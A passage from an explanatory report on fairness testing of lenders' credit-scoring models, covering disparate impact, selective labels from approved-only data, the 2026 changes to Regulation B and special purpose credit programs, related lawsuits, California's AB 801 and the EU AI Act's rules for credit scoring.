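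Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. These teams check whether a model's features stand in for race or another protected characteristic. They also check the riskiest models, such as those that decide who gets a loan, for "disparate impact", which occurs when a neutral-looking policy disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient business reason.

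One common test is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate in one group divided by the rate in another. In the running example it is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5. Like demographic parity, this ratio covers refused applicants but can't show how many of them were creditworthy.

Repayment matters when a lender has to justify a disparity. One lawyer's firm compares a model's predictions with each group's historic default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the differences between groups worse. But those rates cover only people who borrowed, so in the running example they would leave out the 475 creditworthy people the lender refused.

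Black and colleagues don't describe any lender that estimates refused applicants' outcomes for its fairness tests, or that approves some applicants it would otherwise refuse to see how they turn out. But the interviews weren't designed to be representative and much of this work is confidential, so some lenders may do these things.

When a model shows a disparity, many lenders search for a "less discriminatory alternative", a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most participants described removing one feature at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. Other firms accept no loss of performance. One participant recalled modelers arguing that a change of 0.000001 in a model's ranking score was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms may let a model's performance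 decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce disparities.

Selective labels make a strict tolerance harder to meet. Suppose an alternative model would approve florists, and a lender compares it with the current model on past borrowers. Those borrowers include no florists, so the comparison leaves out the 94% of florists who would repay. If the alternative ranks past borrowers even slightly less well, a lender that accepts no loss will reject it, although it might be fairer and more profitable in use.

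Fair-lending teams usually advise executives, who make the decisions. One lawyer told the researchers, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." That view leaves little room for exploration, which usually loses money at first. Participants also said that regulators' examinations drove their work much more than lawsuits did, so they may do less of it if examiners stop asking about disparities.

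### Which remedies use protected characteristics

US law forbids lenders from basing a decision on a protected characteristic, which lawyers call "disparate treatment". Only some of the remedies let an applicant's group affect the decision about her.

| Remedy | Does her group affect the decision? | When the lender needs group data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Yes | When deciding |
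| Exploration at different rates for each group | Yes | When deciding |
| Fairness penalty in training, with group left out of the model's features | No | In training |
| Choosing the fairest of several finished models | No | In testing |
| Reject inference with group left out of the features | No | Only to measure gaps |
| Exploration at the same rate for everyone below the cut-off | No | Only to measure gaps |

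The first two remedies carry the clearest legal risk, since two people with identical files could face different cut-offs or odds of approval because of their race. Exploring at the same rate for everyone avoids this, but it costs more to learn about a small group that way. If 5% of refused applicants belong to the group, the lender has to make about 2,000 extra loans to see 100 outcomes from its members.

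Lenders are often more cautious than the table suggests. Many participants in the study by Black and colleagues said their firms kept demographic data away from the people who build models, because the firms feared that using it at any stage of development could count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law, which would rule out a fairness penalty in training.

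The separation also makes disparities harder to fix. One engineer said modelers might learn only that they had to change a model, without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong. Another lender lets its modelers run an automatic estimate of bias, but limits the number of runs so that they can't use it to infer applicants' race. Some firms are comfortable using group data to choose among finished models. So group cut-offs and penalties in training, the fairness constraints researchers have studied most, are among the remedies US lenders are least willing to use.

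### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies it through rules called Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed language under which lenders could be liable for disparate impact. Regulation B now states that the Act does not recognize such claims. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change.

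The CFPB argues that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race and sex, and lacks the wording about effects found in some other civil rights laws. The earlier version of Regulation B relied on congressional committee reports from the 1970s, which the Bureau considers weaker evidence than the Act's text. The Bureau also worries that the threat of liability discourages lenders from trying new methods and leads them to consider race or sex when designing policies, which the Act was meant to prevent.

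Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and a majority opposed it. Critics argued that the Act's text and history and decades of official interpretation support disparate-impact claims. They also said such claims become more important as lenders use more complex AI, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

An industry group replied that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy people and to drop policies that prevent prudent loans. Selective labels weaken that argument because a lender that has never seen a florist repay won't approve creditworthy florists, even if it wants to.

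The new rule doesn't settle whether the Act itself covers disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does, while the CFPB stated in its proposal that no court had specifically held this. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not most of the unsecured personal loans that online lenders make.

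The rule removes a strong federal reason for lenders to measure gaps and search for fairer models, though it doesn't require them to stop. Its warning about considering race when designing policies may also make lenders more nervous about fairness constraints.

### Special purpose credit programs

Until 2026, US law let for-profit lenders restrict a special purpose credit program to people who shared a characteristic such as race or sex, despite the ban on disparate treatment. The lender needed a written plan that named the group and described how the program would work. The group also had to consist of people who probably wouldn't get such credit under the lender's usual standards, or would get it on worse terms.

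That condition nearly describes the people missing from approved-only data. Lenders used these programs mainly to widen access to credit, but the loans would also have shown how people whom the ordinary model refused repaid. A program could therefore have served as a lawful form of exploration by group.

The April rule closed most of this route. It bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies, and it adds other requirements, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, from the law firm Steptoe, lists race, sex and religion among the characteristics the rule prohibits or restricts. NCLC goes further, concluding that for-profit lenders can, in practice, no longer offer such programs.

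Regulators then withdrew their earlier advice. In June, the CFPB rescinded a 2020 opinion on how to set up a program, to remove potentially confusing language (Lee, 2026, *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*). The Bureau called the advice "now outdated" (Law360, *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*). In August, seven federal agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer the programs (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already ended theirs (Place, 2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*).

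A lender can still explore without choosing people by group. It could approve a random 5% of applicants below its cut-off, or of applicants with a short credit history. The second plan would reach more members of any group whose credit files tend to be thin. But if a lender chose a feature because it closely tracked race, critics could argue that it was using the feature as a proxy for race.

### Lawsuits and California's response

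On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights group, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They want to stop the changes on disparate impact and special purpose credit programs, and a third change that narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. In a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) argues that discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms in financial products that use AI, and that the credit programs help overcome its effects.

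This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. NCLC describes another case seeking to overturn it, in the federal court for the District of Columbia. If either succeeds, lenders could again face disparate-impact claims under Regulation B and might again be able to offer lending programs for particular groups.

California has tried to replace some of the federal oversight. Its Fair Lending Examination Act (AB 801) became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 801*, 2026). The state's financial regulator must now examine the banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders it oversees at least once every four years to check that they comply with the antidiscrimination laws that apply to mortgage lending.

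According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June version of the bill, *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026), supporters argued that federal agencies had cut back their examinations and that state laws mean little if nobody checks compliance. Bankers replied that the bill's examinations would duplicate existing ones and take up the time of small banks' limited compliance staff, which could raise costs for borrowers.

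The bill originally covered all of a lender's financial business, but its author agreed to limit it to mortgages, so the new examinations do not cover an online company that makes only unsecured personal loans. The author also agreed to include discriminatory effects under a state housing law when they have no legitimate business reason. Examiners may therefore look at unequal results in mortgage lending, but the summary of the law includes no duty to estimate or collect refused applicants' outcomes.

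### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing selective labels directly. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and statistically suitable for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs, and identify gaps in the data and ways to address them.

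A lender uses its credit model on everyone who applies, so a developer whose data covers only approved applicants has good reason to treat the refused applicants as one of these gaps. The Act doesn't specify how to fill it. A developer could infer the missing outcomes, buy records from other lenders, or have the lender approve some applicants it would normally refuse. The Act also doesn't set a particular measure of fairness or a limit on the difference between groups.

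Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. That risk closely matches the data loop, but it is less clear whether the duty applies to a lender that replaces its model with a retrained one every few months.

The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system and they follow strict safeguards. This makes it easier to test for gaps between groups than under the separation many US lenders maintain. The provision doesn't permit lenders to set different cut-offs by ethnicity.

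The Act first set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The EU's amendments, known as the digital omnibus, postpone it to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring.
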